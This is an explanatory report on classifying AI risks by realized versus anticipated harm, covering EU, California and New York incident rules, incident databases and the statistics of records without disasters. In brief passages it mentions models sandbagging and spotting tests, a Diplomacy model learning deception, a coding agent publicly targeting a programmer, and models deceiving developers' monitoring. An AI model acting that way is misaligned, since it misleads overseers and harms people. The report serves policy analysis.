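# Classifying AI Risks by Observed Harm, and the Problem of Failures Without Precedent

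## What risk classification is and what evidence it can use

Risk classification sorts AI systems, or their uses, into classes that carry different legal duties. An email spam filter usually falls into a class with hardly any duties, while software that steers a dangerous machine may fall into one where the developer has to test it, document it and report its failures. Sorting them requires some reason to think one system is more dangerous than another. That reason can be realized harm, which has already happened and can be documented, or anticipated harm, which people expect or fear but which has not happened yet. Realized harm is easier to trust as evidence, but general-purpose AI has been in wide use for only a few years, and some of the failures that worry researchers most have no past cases.

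### Risk, and why lawmakers use classes

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with how severe the harm is. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is something bad that might happen. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) give the example of a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area.

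The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them. Suppose a plant has about one small solvent leak a year, costing $50,000, and a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a tank rupture that would cost $500 million. Each has an expected loss of $50,000 a year. Few people would treat them as equal, and the word "combination" lets lawmakers give extra weight to a loss that nobody could undo. After ten years, the managers will have records of about ten leaks and, almost certainly, no rupture.

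Kaminski (2023), in the law review article *Regulating the Risks of AI*, points out that courts normally deal with an injury that has already happened to a particular person, whereas risk analysis considers possible future harm across whole populations. A regulator can be sure that some system will hurt somebody without knowing who, when or how. Kaminski also notes that this population-wide view can obscure a terrible harm to a few people when many others gain modestly, and that harms that are hard to measure, such as a loss of dignity, tend to get less weight than harms that can be quantified.

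Regulators sort AI systems into risk classes because there are far too many systems to estimate probability and severity for each one, and most don't deserve the effort. In *Risk levels*, Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games among the vast majority of applications that present no particular risk. Classes let officials leave those nearly alone and spend their time elsewhere. Matching burden to danger in this way is legally known as proportionality, and *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* treats it as one of the principles behind the Act's four tiers, which run from prohibited to largely unregulated. Developers also know roughly which duties will apply before they build anything.

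Risk classes are crude, so a careful developer can end up with the same paperwork as a careless one. The line between two classes is never purely technical, because it depends on how much danger people should accept and in return for what. Kaminski warns that risk regulation can present this kind of policy decision as a technical one.

General-purpose models are even harder to classify, since the same model might write birthday cards in one place and control industrial equipment in another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. Classifying risk by use will miss a flaw that all of these uses share.

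### From hazard to harm

A hypothetical example can explain most of the vocabulary. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks with little human oversight, controls the valves at a chemical plant where one tank holds chlorine. It receives pressure and temperature readings and sends commands to open or close each valve.

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm that exists before anything goes wrong, such as a tank of toxic gas with software that can open its outlet valve without human approval.

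One night a pressure sensor sticks, and the agent, acting on the false reading, sends the command to open the outlet valve. An interlock, a device that physically blocks the valve in unsafe conditions, holds it shut. This is a *precursor*, an event that completes some of the steps leading to an accident. A month later the sensor sticks again while the interlock is away for repair. The valve opens, and a worker who happens to be standing at the panel closes it by hand before any gas gets out. This is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are also precursors, but the term "near miss" suits cases where very little prevented the accident.

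On the third occasion nobody is at the panel, and chlorine escapes. This is an *incident*, an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. The *realized harm* is the damage the escape caused, such as a worker's injured lungs and three days of lost production. The distinction matters for counting because one incident can cause several harms.

People who collect such events classify near misses differently. Perset and Aranda call them "hazards", defined as events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about AI failures, includes both realized and near harms, according to *RiskLens* (2026), a paper on using old incidents to assess new products. The worker's near miss at the panel would therefore be an entry in the database but only a hazard under Perset and Aranda's definition. Anyone comparing two totals should first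 check whether both include near misses.

Perset and Aranda also grade incidents by severity. If the worker dies, the escape is a serious incident. If the gas drifts over a town that may be unable to cope using only its own resources, the escape is a disaster. Under their definitions, smaller incidents can add up to a serious one, and psychological harm counts as harm to health.

In the same story, forty plants run the same agent, a software update gives every copy the same flaw, and all forty release gas on the same afternoon. Plants in the story have leaked before, but there is no record of forty leaking together for one reason. This is an *unprecedented failure*, one with no earlier case from which to estimate how often it happens or how bad it gets. The mechanism is plausible. Bengio and colleagues describe how a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends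 on it.

### Kinds of evidence, from firmest to least firm

A classifier at the chemical regulator should look at five main kinds of evidence, listed below in order of how much a person has to assume to conclude from each that a system will hurt people.

**Counted harms** need the fewest assumptions. One documented case proves that a kind of harm can happen, and sometimes that is all the classifier needs to show. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) opens with such cases, including a $25.6 million financial scam and explosives attacks planned with help from AI systems. To learn how often a harm happens, the classifier also needs a denominator. Ten chlorine leaks across twelve plants are a much higher rate than ten across twelve thousand. For AI, that denominator is frequently missing. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI in scams, blackmail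 and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. Counts also describe past systems, which may not resemble the one being classified. The approach in *RiskLens* partly gets around this by comparing structured descriptions of a new product and of old incidents, then recommending the most relevant cases. This helps an assessor think of what could go wrong, but it does not supply a probability.

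**Near misses** provide evidence sooner than accidents do. When safeguards mostly work, near misses far outnumber accidents, and each one shows that a path to harm exists, how far events went along it and what stopped them. A near miss does not show how often the last safeguard will fail. Someone also has to judge that the event could have caused harm and then report it, even though nobody was hurt and the report may be embarrassing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes near-miss reporting among the choices that designers of a reporting system face.

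**Tests** include benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scores, and red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. A test that finds a failure is stronger evidence than one that finds none. If the valve agent opens the chlorine outlet in a simulator when testers feed it a false reading, that proves it can do so. If it never does, the testers may not have found the right false reading. Bengio and colleagues write that the absence of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low, and that red teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs.

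Benchmark scores can fail to reflect how a model behaves in use. When researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the versions without this training. Experimenters have also observed models performing below their ability during evaluations, which is called sandbagging, and models have become better at telling tests from real use. A clean test result from a capable model is therefore weaker evidence than one from a pressure gauge, which cannot detect that it is being tested.

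**Causal models** break an accident into steps and assign a probability to each. Suppose the agent acts on a false reading one day in 100, the interlock is out for repair one day in 50, and nobody is near the panel one day in 20. If these events are independent, all three happen on the same day once in 100,000 days, or about once in 274 years. Engineers call the full-scale version probabilistic risk assessment, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the methods researchers have adapted for advanced AI.

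The result depends heavily on the conditions being unrelated. Suppose the repair visit that disables the interlock also knocks the sensor loose, so that false readings occur only on repair days. The first two conditions then coincide one day in 100 rather than one in 5,000, and the accident happens about every five and a half years, even though none of the three original numbers has changed. A causal model can establish which steps matter and what follows if the inputs are right, but it can't reveal a step that its builders forgot.

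**Expert judgment** fills the remaining gaps. A common procedure is the Delphi method, which uses a series of questionnaires to build a consensus among a panel. It shows what informed people believe and how much they disagree, which is useful but is not the same as knowing the risk. Experts have disagreed widely about severe AI risks. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded that some experts thought dangers such as a loss of human control over AI were decades away, while others thought that severe public safety dangers could come within a few years. Contributors to the 2026 edition still differ on how severe the risks may become.

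This order ranks the kinds of evidence by firmness, not usefulness. For the forty plants there are no counts and perhaps no near misses, so a classifier has to use tests, models and opinion or have no evidence at all. According to Bengio and colleagues, the evidence on AI is uneven in the same way, with robust empirical support now available for harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while evidence about risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. One kind of evidence can also contribute to another. Near misses supply numbers for a causal model, and experts usually decide which steps the model includes.

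Whatever evidence a classifier uses, it needs a baseline. *Marginal risk* is the risk that AI adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Chlorine tanks also leaked under human operators, so if a tank run by an AI agent leaks once a decade, that might look alarming or like an improvement, depending on what the agent replaced.

### Two ways to be wrong, and the evidence dilemma

Suppose the regulator puts valve agents in the lightest class and then a town fills with gas. That is a *false negative*, a real hazard that regulators left alone or acted on too late, as they did with asbestos and, for some years, with CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. If the regulator instead bans the agents, and later evidence shows that they would never have opened the valve, that is a *false positive*, a regulated hazard that turned out not to be real. False negatives get more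 publicity because they produce victims. A false positive can go unnoticed for a long time, since there may be no operating record after a ban.

The *evidence threshold* is the amount and kind of evidence that lawmakers require before they impose a rule. Bengio and colleagues call the trade-off in setting it the "evidence dilemma". They argue that policymakers who act too early risk ineffective or even harmful interventions, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies vulnerable. They trace this to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers holding information that outsiders lack. The pace of AI development makes the dilemma worse, since the best systems improve noticeably from month to month and major legislation typically takes years.

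Waiting for evidence may also close off options. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a version of the dilemma in which a sudden leap in capabilities makes the risk impossible to mitigate. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel on AI told governments that they need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that the chance to act may have passed before the evidence becomes clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). These warnings don't settle how much evidence should be required before acting. The precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against serious harm without full proof, is one answer, but it has critics.

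The dilemma is worst for failures that are rare, extreme or new. Counting past harm works best when failures are frequent and moderate, because records build up quickly and society can withstand the harm while it learns. Kaminski makes a related point, that risk regulation as a whole copes better with dangers people can name and quantify than with complete surprises. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence can lead to systematic neglect of certain risks. The neglect would be systematic because the same kinds of failure lack records every time. Solvent leaks at the imaginary plant will lead to a rule within a few years. But a plant whose tank has a one-in-100 chance of rupturing each year has about a 90 percent chance of getting through its first decade without a rupture, and its record will then look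 the same as that of a plant a hundred times safer.

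## Realized harm: how AI laws and incident databases count it

The EU AI Act imposes heavy duties by two main routes, and documented harm matters much more in the first. That route covers particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. The Act lists high-risk areas, and past harm is one of eleven criteria the European Commission must consider before extending the list. The second route covers general-purpose models and depends on their capability, so a developer can face strict duties even if its model has never hurt anyone.

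### Adding a use to the high-risk list

The list, in Annex III of the Act, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. In each area it names particular uses, such as marking students' work or examining asylum applications. The provider of a system built for one of these uses, usually the company that developed it, has to manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible.

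Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add a use to the list of high-risk uses without new legislation, although Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can object. The use must fall within one of the list's eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must equal or exceed the risk from uses already listed. The wording does not specify whether a new use must be as dangerous as the most dangerous use on the list or only the least dangerous.

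The Commission can't add an AI product outside the eight areas to Annex III this way, however much harm the product has caused. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

To judge whether the risk is high enough, the Commission considers criteria (a) to (k). Criterion (e) covers the extent to which the use has already caused harm or raised significant concerns about the likelihood of harm. Reports or documented allegations to national authorities can demonstrate these concerns, so an allegation can count before anyone has proved it. But someone must have used or studied the system and recorded the concern, which means a new product with no users will usually have no evidence under (e).

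Other criteria concern harm that may still happen. Under (f), the Commission considers how intense the harm could be and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group. Under (i), it considers whether people could easily correct or reverse the outcome, but effects on health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. Since Article 7 concerns only those kinds of risk, (i) can hardly ever be a reason to leave a use off the list.

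The remaining criteria include how widely people use the system, whether a human can override it, whether those affected can opt out, how vulnerable they are, what benefits the system brings and what protection other EU laws already give. Article 7 assigns no weights to the criteria. If schools started buying software that decides which pupils a counsellor sees first, and nobody had complained about it, there would be no evidence of harm under (e). The Commission could still list this use if it judged the risk comparable to that of a use already listed, such as marking exams. It could reach that judgment because the people affected are children who can't opt out and a mistake might leave a suicidal pupil waiting. Realized harm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for listing a use.

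Applying the same criteria, the Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, if removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. A lack of complaints would count in favour of removal, even if the cause was poor reporting rather than safety.

Article 7 does not apply yet because it is in the chapter of high-risk rules, which has been postponed. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

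A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date is also exempt from the Act's high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. Providers may therefore never have to report harm from the products that have been in use longest, which are also the ones we could learn most about from past harm.

In the same regulation, lawmakers responded to harm that was already widespread. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools made for this purpose, as well as general tools that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such output and whose providers lack adequate safeguards. The lawmakers' stated reasons include the "deployment and widespread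 use" of such systems since the Act passed in 2024. They did not need Article 7 because they were amending the Act itself, but the ban took effect about two and a half years after the original law.

### Classifying models by capability

Article 51 sets a different test for general-purpose models, which count as having "systemic risk" if their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though the provider may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if it judges the model equally capable or influential. Providers of these models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and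 the 2026 regulation did not change that date.

Training compute is useful for classifying AI models because a developer knows the number before release, when there is no record of harm to consult. But it doesn't measure the probability or severity of harm, and two models with the same compute may be dangerous to very different degrees, depending on their training data, their safeguards and the tools they can operate. The thresholds also vary between laws. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, while California's law on advanced models, SB 53, starts at 10^26, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU presumption but outside SB 53.

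### What developers have to report

Reporting rules determine which harms regulators will be able to count later. Article 73 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents", a term that Article 3(49) defines. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote it, the term covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

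- a person's death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider has two days to report an infrastructure failure of this kind, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report any other incident.

In the chlorine example, the provider would have to report the escape that injured a worker, but not the night when the interlock held the valve shut or the night when a worker closed it by hand. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73. Given the definition, these reports can reveal a risk early in a series of accidents, but not before the first one.

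Parliament and the Council did not postpone Article 73, but it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules on which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. For now it therefore covers few systems, if any. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Under the 2026 regulation, the AI Office will also receive the reports on most high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so reports of model failures and product failures should go to the same regulator.

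California wrote a definition of its own. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

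- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

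This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

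California's SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, and papers differ in which definition they give. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. The definition for reporting, in section 22757.11(d) of the Business and Professions Code, includes theft of model weights if it leads to death or bodily injury. The definition in section 1107(c) of the Labor Code, which helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection, also includes theft that leads to property damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, include property damage, while Sidhu and colleagues quote the version without it.

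If thieves copied a model's weights and used the model to steal $200 million from bank accounts, nobody would be hurt and the loss would be well below a billion dollars. The theft would be a critical safety incident under whistleblower law, but the developer would probably have no duty to report it to the state. Gomez and colleagues criticize SB 53 for waiting until harm is confirmed, and their reading of the weight-theft clause is more generous than the clause that applies.

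An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's four-part reporting definition but sets a shorter deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

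| Rule | Who reports | What sets off the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | One of four kinds of serious harm or rights infringement | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Four kinds of critical safety incident; only deception of the developer needs no actual harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
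| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same four kinds as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

The public will learn little from the American reports. Both states exempt them from public-records requests and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Because few events are likely to meet the definitions, these summaries may contain almost nothing, and readers won't be able to tell whether the models are safe or the reporting threshold is high.

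### Incident databases and what they leave out

Most public knowledge of AI harm comes from databases run by volunteers, researchers and international bodies, and these rely heavily on press coverage. The best known is the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Editors record public allegations without ruling on whether each one is true. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives a total of more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports about them as of September 2024. Gomez and colleagues' 2026 test used entries numbered as high as 1375, so the collection has probably nearly doubled since then, though entry numbers are only a rough guide to the total.

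The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that follows Perset and Aranda's stricter division between incidents and hazards. It classed one entry, about a warning that AI will displace workers, as a hazard. The explanation, labelled as AI-generated, was that no harm had yet occurred. A third repository, AIAAIC, includes potential harm, but its definition covers only events that become public.

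The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its reports from the AI Incident Database, so it is not an independent count. A language model classifies each incident by cause, type of harm, severity and risk level under the EU AI Act. In an earlier version of the results, about 3 percent of incidents involved uses that the Act would prohibit, 35 percent involved high-risk uses, and the remaining 62 percent or so fell into the lightly regulated classes. Deepfake video was the most common purpose of the systems involved. In the category for malicious use, 329 of 426 incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

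If those shares are roughly right, most publicly recorded harm comes from systems outside the law's top two classes. The shares may be wrong, because a language model assigned the classes from news reports and the figures predate the ban on intimate deepfakes. Lawmakers also had some reason not to build their classes around scams, which depend on a criminal and were already illegal before the AI Act. Even so, an Annex III based on the database alone would have been quite different.

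Events also have to pass through several steps before they enter a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes these as a funnel. Someone has to recognize that AI was involved, and the information has to reach a person who reports it. Biases at each step multiply. In an invented example with three steps, a viral chatbot scandal with a 90 percent chance of passing each one would have a 73 percent chance of inclusion. A harm with a 20 percent chance at each step would have less than a 1 percent chance, so the scandal would be about ninety times as likely to appear.

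The paper's example of a harm that goes unrecorded is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. Annex III covers this kind of use, so the Commission may find the least evidence of harm under criterion (e) in some of the areas where the list matters most.

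*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and of what companies disclosed to investors, notes that databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That could mean that its products are unusually harmful, that many people use them, or that its name attracts press coverage. The count can't show which without a denominator.

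*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC. It warns that slow harms such as dependency, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems rarely produce a single reportable event, so the databases probably under-count them. Every case in the sample came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contains a child's own account.

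Trends in incident counts are no more reliable than totals. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, public attention to AI produces more reports, which can make incidents appear to grow with usage even when the rate of harm is constant. But as AI becomes routine, each failure gets less coverage and under-reporting grows. These effects bias the trend in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either one is. Company figures have a similar problem, since the number of accounts a company bans depends partly on how hard it looks for abuse.

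Even a perfect record would need a rule for what counts as one incident, and current practice is inconsistent. The AI Incident Database has a single entry, number 1329, for the sexualized images that thousands of uncoordinated users made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. It has four entries for a cluster of influence operations funded by Russian military intelligence. Comparing the two by number of entries would make the influence operations look like a problem four times as big.

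### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested on paper whether rules for escalating incidents (passing them up to authorities who can act) would catch the incidents they are supposed to catch. They wrote eight criteria, drawing on AI law and on older regimes for epidemics, banking, aviation and nuclear safety. They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, varying details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change.

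The assessor applies the criteria in order, first asking whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. Incidents involving help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of developer control are escalated immediately, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Otherwise, the assessor checks whether earlier incidents had the same root cause and, if so, assesses the whole cluster together. The assessor then considers, in order, the type and severity of harm on a five-level scale, spread across borders, irreversible damage in other countries, and whether a near miss has revealed a flaw that other systems may have. The possible results are "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (a warning or support is enough) and "discard".

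| Incident | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | A state-sponsored group used the coding tool Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Sexualized deepfakes | Thousands of users made non-consensual images with Grok | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Researchers got into the data of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
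| Psychological harm | Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, with reports of deaths | Escalate |
| Hostile coding agent | An agent researched and publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities stopped a suspected attack; nobody has confirmed a role for AI | Discard |
| Military targeting | The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
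| Unreported warning sign | OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Influence campaigns | Russian military intelligence funded mass-produced fake news | Escalate |
| Poisoned training data | A pro-Kremlin network of more than 280 websites spread disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. The results for the two diffuse cases, deepfakes and psychological harm, are less convincing. Gomez and colleagues report that both escalated once they treated the many small harms as a cluster and found the whole severe enough. But they also report that, under the scale's numerical descriptions, neither reached level 4, the threshold for escalation, in any single category of harm. Both reached level 3 in several categories, and the framework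 has no way to add categories together. The escalations therefore seem to rest on the assessors' judgment that the total was severe, which may well be correct but does not follow from the criteria.

Ten incidents are a small sample, and the team that designed the criteria also chose the incidents and assessed them. The team acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. Its conclusions about existing laws come from reading those laws in light of the ten cases. They are plausible, and a reader can check most of them against the statutes.

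Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in existing rules that lead to under-detection:

A developer may see a model help with a weapon, or discover that someone has copied its weights, without ever learning whether harm followed. Yet Article 3(49) of the AI Act and most of SB 53 count an event as an incident only if it results in harm. SB 53's clause on deception does not require harm, and the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights is a partial exception.

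Assessing incidents one at a time can understate their combined severity. A single deepfake might score 2 or 3 for severity, while millions of them together might score 4 or 5. DORA, the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, requires firms to add up computer failures that have the same root cause. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act contains an equivalent requirement.

Some harm thresholds are hard to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether an output has infringed an EU law on fundamental rights, or when harm to health becomes "serious". SB 53 has clear numbers, 50 people or $1 billion, but moderate harms fall far below them, although one injury is enough if it follows weight theft or loss of control. DORA has intermediate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

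Some harms are continuous, with no start, end or single victim, which makes them hard to count as incidents. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An incident-reporting system would have to either stay on permanent alert for this or never raise an alert at all. Gomez and colleagues suggest following banks, which tolerate a baseline of fraud and act when losses rise above it. That would require agreed categories and continuous data, but companies currently publish occasional snapshots with different definitions.

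Applying a harm threshold requires a definition of harm, and applying that definition requires data. Gomez and colleagues add that developers usually have the earliest evidence and the least incentive to report it, while the people who could judge the harm never see what triggered it.

The team also considered 27 possible criteria before settling on eight, and it dropped novelty. It reasoned that the checks for earlier patterns and near misses already capture whatever matters about a new kind of event. That is doubtful for unprecedented failures. An incident with no predecessors can't join a cluster, so it has to qualify on its own severity, as a near miss, or as one of the few events that someone foresaw and listed for immediate escalation.

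### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are programs that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. There is a good deal of evidence about harm from conversations with chatbots, including reports of hospitalizations and deaths. The AI Incident Database groups these reports under one entry covering several companies. However, the 500,000 users in OpenAI's figure only had conversations that showed possible warning signs, and some would have been ill even without ChatGPT. Nobody has published a comparison that would show how much chatbots add to the risk.

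Under Article 7, criterion (e) would favour adding companion chatbots to the high-risk list. So would (b), which concerns how widely people use a system, and (h), which concerns users who are vulnerable for reasons such as age. But the Commission would also have to weigh the benefits under (j), since some lonely people may be better off with a chatbot.

The Commission may be unable to add companion chatbots to the high-risk list under Article 7, however strong the evidence of harm becomes, because companionship is not one of the eight areas. A chatbot that infers emotions from a user's voice might count as emotion recognition, which is in the biometrics area, and one marketed as a treatment might be a medical device. An ordinary text companion seems to be neither. Other parts of the Act still apply, including a duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine and a ban on systems that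 exploit vulnerabilities linked to age or disability in ways that cause significant harm. But lawmakers would have to amend the Act to apply the detailed high-risk duties, as they did to address intimate deepfakes.

The operator of an AI companion would also be outside Article 73, which covers only high-risk systems. If a user died, the company behind the underlying model might have to report under Article 55, but only if the model was in the systemic-risk class. A start-up using a smaller model would probably have no reporting duty under either article. In California, a suicide after months of conversation would not obviously involve loss of control of the model, and one death is far fewer than the 50 that the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires. The incident rules would therefore mostly fail to count a harm that the press has covered for years.

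### Help with a biological weapon

There is no documented attack in which an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon. The nearest case in the stress test is the alleged ricin plot, which involves a toxin. Gomez and colleagues discarded it because nobody had confirmed AI involvement and the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology. Someone who classified AI risks by recorded harm would therefore have no biological weapons case to classify.

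Article 7 would not help, since making weapons isn't an Annex III area either. But Article 51 doesn't depend on uses or victims. A model falls into the systemic-risk class as soon as it passes the compute threshold, and its provider then has to look for dangers that may never have materialized. The Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can meet these duties, lists four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; offensive cyber capabilities; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. SB 53 similarly requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from expert-level help with a biological weapon.

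Once the model is in use, however, the reporting rules again depend on realized harm. Suppose a developer's monitoring system finds that a user has obtained detailed, accurate help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The developer can read the conversation but can't tell whether the user has a laboratory. Under Article 3(49), this is not a serious incident until one of the outcomes listed in the definition has occurred. In California and New York, it is not a critical safety incident unless the model also deceived its developer or the harm has occurred. The developer could still call the police, and most presumably would. In the framework that Gomez and colleagues propose, the conversation alone would be enough for immediate escalation, much as a single case of smallpox is enough for a government to notify the World Health Organization. This is one of several proposed triggers that would create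 a duty before anyone is hurt.

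## Unprecedented failures: what a record without disasters shows

Some people take the lack of any documented AI-assisted biological attack as evidence that the danger is small. The strength of that evidence depends on how many opportunities there have been for such an attack and whether anyone would have recognized one.

### Three senses of "unprecedented"

Some failures have never happened, although people have described how they could. A rupture of the imaginary plant's chlorine tank is one. A regulator has no ruptures to count, but can list the steps that could lead to one, inspect the valves and test the software.

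Other failures, such as the simultaneous leak at forty plants, have happened only on a smaller scale. Extrapolating from small failures to large ones works only if both have the same causes. Single leaks come from stuck sensors, but the forty would come from one bad software update, so records of single leaks give little idea of how likely the larger failure is.

There are also failures that nobody has imagined. Kolt, a legal scholar, calls the AI versions "algorithmic black swans", after Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards, and quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's remark that "things that have never happened before happen all the time." AI's abilities have repeatedly surprised its developers, which gives some support to Sagan's point. One model went from failing completely at logic and maths questions to near-perfect accuracy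 when researchers trained it for longer. Another, trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy, unexpectedly learned to deceive its opponents. People don't look for failures they haven't thought of, so a regulator can't be sure that none have already happened.

The statistics below mostly concern failures that people have described and that have never happened. Failures nobody has imagined are harder in every respect.

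### What zero events prove

Suppose that every trial of a system (a flight, say, or a year of operation) carries the same probability p of disaster, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a disaster is then (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a long clean record surprising, so we can ask how large p could be before the record became too surprising to believe. Statisticians usually draw that line at 5 percent:

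(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, known as the "rule of three", means that after n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that still fits the record is about 3/n.

A disaster-free record puts an upper limit on the risk. Ten years without a disaster are consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with any annual risk from zero to 26 percent.

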